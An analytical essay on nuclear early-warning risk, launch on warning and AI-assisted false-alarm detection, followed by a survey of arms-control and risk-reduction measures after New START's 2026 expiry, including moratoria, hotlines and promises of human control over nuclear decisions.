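A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is. A state prepared to absorb an attack before retaliating can survive both errors. Its leaders can wait out a false alarm, and if the system misses an attack, the surviving forces can still retaliate. For a state that relies on launching on warning, a false alarm may start a nuclear war and a missed attack may destroy the arsenal. Such a state therefore gains more from better software, but is also in greater danger if the software is bad.

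Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real. Let L be the harm from launching at a false alarm, and W the harm from waiting when the attack is real. The expected harm is (1 − p)L from launching and pW from waiting, so launching looks better to the leader when p is greater than L/(L + W). If L is 99 times W, the leader needs to be 99 per cent sure. Fear of a disarming strike makes waiting look more harmful, so the leader needs less certainty to launch. If L is only four times W, 80 per cent is enough.

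Fear also makes the alarm more believable. In the earlier example, the system produced one false alarm per decade, or about a 0.2 per cent chance of one in any week. A leader who puts the chance of attack in a tense week at 2 per cent will conclude that an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real, and will launch. If the true chance of attack is 0.1 per cent, the alarm is 34 per cent likely to be real.

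AI that reduced false alarms tenfold would raise that 34 per cent to 84, and there would be far fewer false alarms to misjudge. This is a strong argument for using it. But if the leader believes the AI is ten times better when it isn't, he will be 99 per cent sure of an alarm that still has a 34 per cent chance of being real. The example assumes that false alarms don't become more common in a crisis, which is probably too optimistic. It also suggests that the Russian analysts who consider malfunctions in radar processing a comparatively small risk are underestimating it, at least if Russia might launch on warning.

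This reasoning also applies outside Russia. Saltini expects AI in early warning to appeal to states whether or not they promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A country's policy on first use is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and whether it would wait for an attack to land matters more. She notes warnings from analysts and governments that China, which has promised no first use, may be moving to launch on warning.

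Russia may also have too few working early-warning satellites. According to *Early warning*, a web page that tracks the Russian system, four of the six new-generation satellites launched since 2015 may have been operational in January 2026, which should be enough for continuous coverage. Podvig, in *Russian Nuclear Forces*, wrote in late December 2025 that only one seemed to be working, and later that the satellites "may not be dead yet". Without them, Russia would depend on ground radars, so its officers would have less time and no independent sensor to check the radars against. AI could speed up radar analysis, but it could not replace the missing satellite data.

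## Which risk-reduction measures are still possible without arms control treaties?

Almost all the treaties under which Russia and the United States checked each other's arsenals have ended. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it for years. In 2021 the two countries extended New START by five years and agreed to start a dialogue on strategic stability. Podvig (2024), in *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control*, recalls that arms control then seemed to be back on track. The dialogue stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, although both countries promised to stay within its numerical limits until it expired. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.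 By September 2026 specialists were debating President Trump's attempt to bring more countries into arms control. Arms Control Association's *Beyond Bilateral* (2026) argues that the same conditions make a comprehensive settlement both more necessary and harder to reach.

Baklitskiy (2020) wrote in November that stopping the collapse of arms control would be an achievement, but only a "temporary calm before the storm", because New START would run out in 2026 even if the two sides extended it. Most of his proposals date from that period. Some of them need a treaty, but several don't.

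### A moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

A moratorium is the simplest substitute for a treaty, since each side only promises not to deploy a weapon and no parliament has to ratify the promise. In his February 2020 paper, Baklitskiy called a moratorium on ground-launched missiles of INF range (500 to 5,500 kilometres) "the best of the existing options". Putin had announced one a year earlier, on condition that the United States did not deploy such missiles either. The United States and NATO refused to discuss it because they believed that one Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, already had INF range, so Russia would have been violating the moratorium from the start.

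In October 2020 Putin added an offer of mutual verification to Russia's proposed moratorium on INF-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Expands Proposal for Moratorium on INF-Range Missiles* (2020), verification would cover Russian military facilities in Kaliningrad and the Aegis Ashore missile defence systems at NATO bases in Europe. The Polish Institute of International Affairs objects in *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe* that even the new version would not keep Russian missiles of this range out of Europe.

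Russia dropped the moratorium in August 2025. PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons* describes the initiative as an easy win for everyone that still failed. It can't have looked easy to NATO, because the two sides disagreed about the range of a missile that already existed. A promise not to deploy the missile could not settle that dispute, and inspectors in Kaliningrad could have confirmed only that it wasn't there.

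### Limits instead of bans

Baklitskiy's next paper, published in Russian in early 2021, covers missile defences, laser weapons and long-range conventional weapons. He considers a ban on these unrealistic but thinks Russia and the United States could agree to limit their numbers and technical qualities, according to PIR Center's *The Security Index Occasional Paper Series Came Out With The New Report* (2021). For example, he thinks a general ban on lasers has little chance because armed forces will inevitably mount them on vehicles, ships and aircraft for short-range air defence. But the atmosphere interferes with lasers on land and at sea, so a limit could concentrate on lasers in orbit or on aircraft, which could most threaten Russia's nuclear forces.

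He makes one exception, arguing that both countries should ban missile defences in space and outside their own territory, whether these use interceptor missiles or newer technologies such as lasers. The ban would restrict the United States far more than Russia, because the United States has missile defence sites in Europe and wants interceptors in orbit. It would presumably demand a lot in return, and Golden Dome has made such a ban even less likely.

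Baklitskiy sees a similar difficulty with conventional missiles. The United States has many more air- and sea-launched cruise missiles than Russia and also plans with China's missiles in mind, so it has little reason to bargain with Moscow over such weapons. In *Solving the Strategic Equation* (2020), he expects any new talks to involve extensive trade-offs between different kinds of weapons.

When negotiators trade concessions on one weapon for concessions on another, a dispute over one can block agreement on all the others. To avoid this, Baklitskiy, Sarah Bidgood and Oliver Meier propose dividing the talks into four tracks in Deep Cuts' *Russian-U.S. Strategic Stability Talks* (2020): strategic offensive arms, non-strategic systems, space and missile defence, and risk reduction. Negotiators would keep the connections between tracks in mind but conclude each agreement when it was ready.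 Deep cuts in strategic arms would probably have to wait for progress on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, but risk reduction could go ahead independently.

Their model is the Nuclear and Space Talks of 1985, which ran three dialogues at once. Those talks led to the INF Treaty in 1987 while the argument about weapons in space continued. But governments can still make one dialogue depend on another. In March 2018 Russia cancelled a round of strategic talks after Washington decided not to hold consultations on cybersecurity.

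### Hotlines and other small steps

In *To Reboot Arms Control, Start with Small Steps* (Defense One, 2020), Baklitskiy, Alexandra Bell and Tong Zhao propose that all P5 countries set up hotlines and notify each other of missile launches. Moscow and Washington already did both. Washington and Beijing had a less developed hotline, and Moscow and Beijing exchanged launch notifications. The article mentions notification arrangements for only two of the ten pairs of P5 countries.

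A launch notification helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Russian officers took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

The article also recommends choosing participants to suit the subject. Russia and the United States could keep negotiating about strategic offensive weapons by themselves, China could join them on missile defence and space, and a larger group could discuss new technologies, in which more countries have a stake. Agreements could also balance one side's advantage against another's. For instance, the United States and Russia have far more nuclear weapons than China, but China has more land-based conventional missiles. The article adds that all nuclear powers should reaffirm the moratorium on nuclear test explosions, and that Moscow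 and Washington will probably have to recruit and train negotiators after a decade without formal talks.

### How much checking is enough?

Small steps mostly avoid verification, the hardest problem in arms control. In *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control* (Dunn, Baklitskiy and Zhao, 2021), Baklitskiy writes that arms control depends on assumptions that look trivial but that not everyone shares. A government has to believe that restricting its adversary is worth accepting restrictions on itself. It has to expect politics and technology to stay stable enough for the agreement to make sense throughout its term. It also has to believe in a "sweet spot" for verification, where inspectors see enough to detect a violation but not enough to learn military secrets. Finally, it has to expect to detect a violation before it matters much and to be able to respond.

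Baklitskiy wasn't sure that everyone who mattered in Moscow and Washington believed all this. He thinks that how much verification is enough and which violations are militarily significant are political questions. He also suspects that people who keep demanding more verification, up to unrealistic levels, are mostly trying to undermine arms control.

In his view, inspections also help by letting officers from hostile armed forces meet in person. He saw few remaining opportunities for such contact, and the end of New START has reduced them further. The loss of one treaty can also weaken the others. Once the INF Treaty was gone, a state could build missiles with ranges just below the threshold at which New START would count them.

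### What the experts in Montreux suggested

By the 2023 UNIDIR retreat, even small steps looked ambitious. Baklitskiy and Opatowski report that participants wanted to resume regular contacts between armed forces, limit offensive forces, increase transparency about arsenals and exercises, and revive the lapsed treaties. One expert thought better political and military relations would reduce the risk most, which for Russia and the West would mean ending the war in Ukraine.

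The report includes a suggestion that Russia and China might be more interested in "deeper predictability" than in transparency. It doesn't define the term, but the distinction makes sense for a state that fears a disarming strike. Revealing where its missiles are may help an attacker find them, while announcing exercises in advance or explaining how its forces would behave in a crisis would be much less risky.

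Participants also saw the norm against using nuclear weapons as a good place to start, because governments already support it. In November 2022, G20 leaders called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible. Narrower rules could build on this, such as a rule against nuclear exercises during a conventional war. Other states could see large exercises themselves, so this rule would need little verification.

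Another idea was to begin with easy subjects, in the hope that they might lead to more ambitious discussions. When wildfires approached the nuclear laboratories at Los Alamos and Arzamas almost two decades earlier, the Americans and Russians had useful discussions about protecting nuclear sites from fire. Firefighters from the nuclear sites could hold such talks again.

The retreat's one suggestion about AI was that the P5 could build on the concept of responsible use of AI if they discussed AI and nuclear weapons. But experts also asked whether emerging technology was a good topic for the P5, or too ambitious and untimely. The American experts added that talks on emerging technologies concentrate more on rules and norms than on verifiable limits, and that Americans had become sceptical of norms that adversaries routinely violate. They still considered the norm against nuclear use indispensable.

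### Promises of human control

The main norm for AI in nuclear forces is that people must stay in control. In a 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. A November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi extended the norm to China, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

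Russia, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were not parties to either statement. Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, the president decides on nuclear use, and Russian analysts generally agree that people should make that decision. Neither the doctrine nor the analysts' view is a promise to other countries about AI.

Some experts at the retreat thought the P5 could jointly recognise that a president or prime minister must be a state's top authority on nuclear decisions. Russia might join, since it could accept this without changing its doctrine. For the same reason, the measure would achieve little, as it would not limit what software may do before the leader decides.

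The critics' complaints about missing definitions and accountability apply to both statements. The 2022 wording is stronger, because "informing" a decision should include early warning, but it doesn't specify which actions are critical or how much human involvement is enough. Outsiders also can't verify compliance, because satellite images can't show whether officers in a command post make up their own minds or approve whatever recommendation appears on the screen.

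Participants at the retreat had the same difficulty with promises about missiles. An American expert suggested that the United States could rule out disarming strikes against Russia and China, and a Russian expert replied that they would first have to explore what that meant. Experts had a more useful idea about China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They suggested that China publish a paper describing the policy and the measures behind it, and consider what its forces and exercises would look like without the policy.

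Governments could also ask what they would do differently in their warning systems or training without their promise of human control. If a government can't name anything, the promise isn't restricting it much.

### Which measures would work for software?

Applying Baklitskiy's proposals to AI is again an inference. Numerical limits would be the hardest to apply. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed it up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Counting copies of a program would be pointless, since a government can make another in minutes. It can also change the program as soon as the inspectors leave.

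To find out what a warning system does, inspectors would need to test its software, which could teach an adversary how to fool the system. Baklitskiy's sweet spot exists only if inspectors can detect a violation with access that a state can safely grant. Missile violations can be detected with fairly little access because launchers are large and satellites can see many of them. Inspecting warning software probably requires more access than a state can safely grant.

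His assumption about stable technology also fails. New START had an initial term of ten years. If developers replaced a model every six months, they would go through 20 versions in that time.

Limits on hardware would still help, because AI that finds a missile launcher can't destroy it without a weapon. A moratorium on intermediate-range missiles would also give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, while a ballistic missile from 2,000 kilometres away takes roughly 12 minutes. If detection and checking take five minutes, a leader has 25 minutes left to respond to the intercontinental missile and seven to respond to the closer one. AI that cut detection and checking to one minute would add four minutes. Keeping intermediate-range missiles away would add 18 minutes, although submarines could still fire from nearby.

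Hotlines and launch notifications should work about as well with AI as without it, because they are useful whether a person or a program raises the alarm. A government could also use a hotline to explain that one of its drones had malfunctioned. Notifications could go directly into the warning software, so nobody would have to relay them to the radar crew. The software would then need protection against forged notices, which an attacker could use to disguise a real strike.

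Military contacts are less reliable for this purpose because nobody can verify what officers say about their software, but they would still be worth having. Officers could tell each other whether a program only sorts signals or also recommends a response, whether a second type of sensor has to confirm its warnings, and how crews practise overruling it. This would make each side somewhat more predictable to the other without revealing the model. The P5's joint glossary of nuclear terms, which experts at the retreat wanted to continue and deepen, would be a good place to define "human in the loop".

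A state could also act alone. In its summary of Bidgood and Revill's 2026 paper on unilateral initiatives, UNIDIR describes such initiatives as fast and flexible, and says their success will probably depend on whether others perceive them as sincere. This is a serious obstacle for software, because announcing that a program no longer recommends launches takes no effort and nobody can check it. Storing warheads apart from missiles would be more convincing, because it takes effort, other states could observe at least some of the preparations for reuniting them, and it would prevent a launch within minutes whatever the software recommended.
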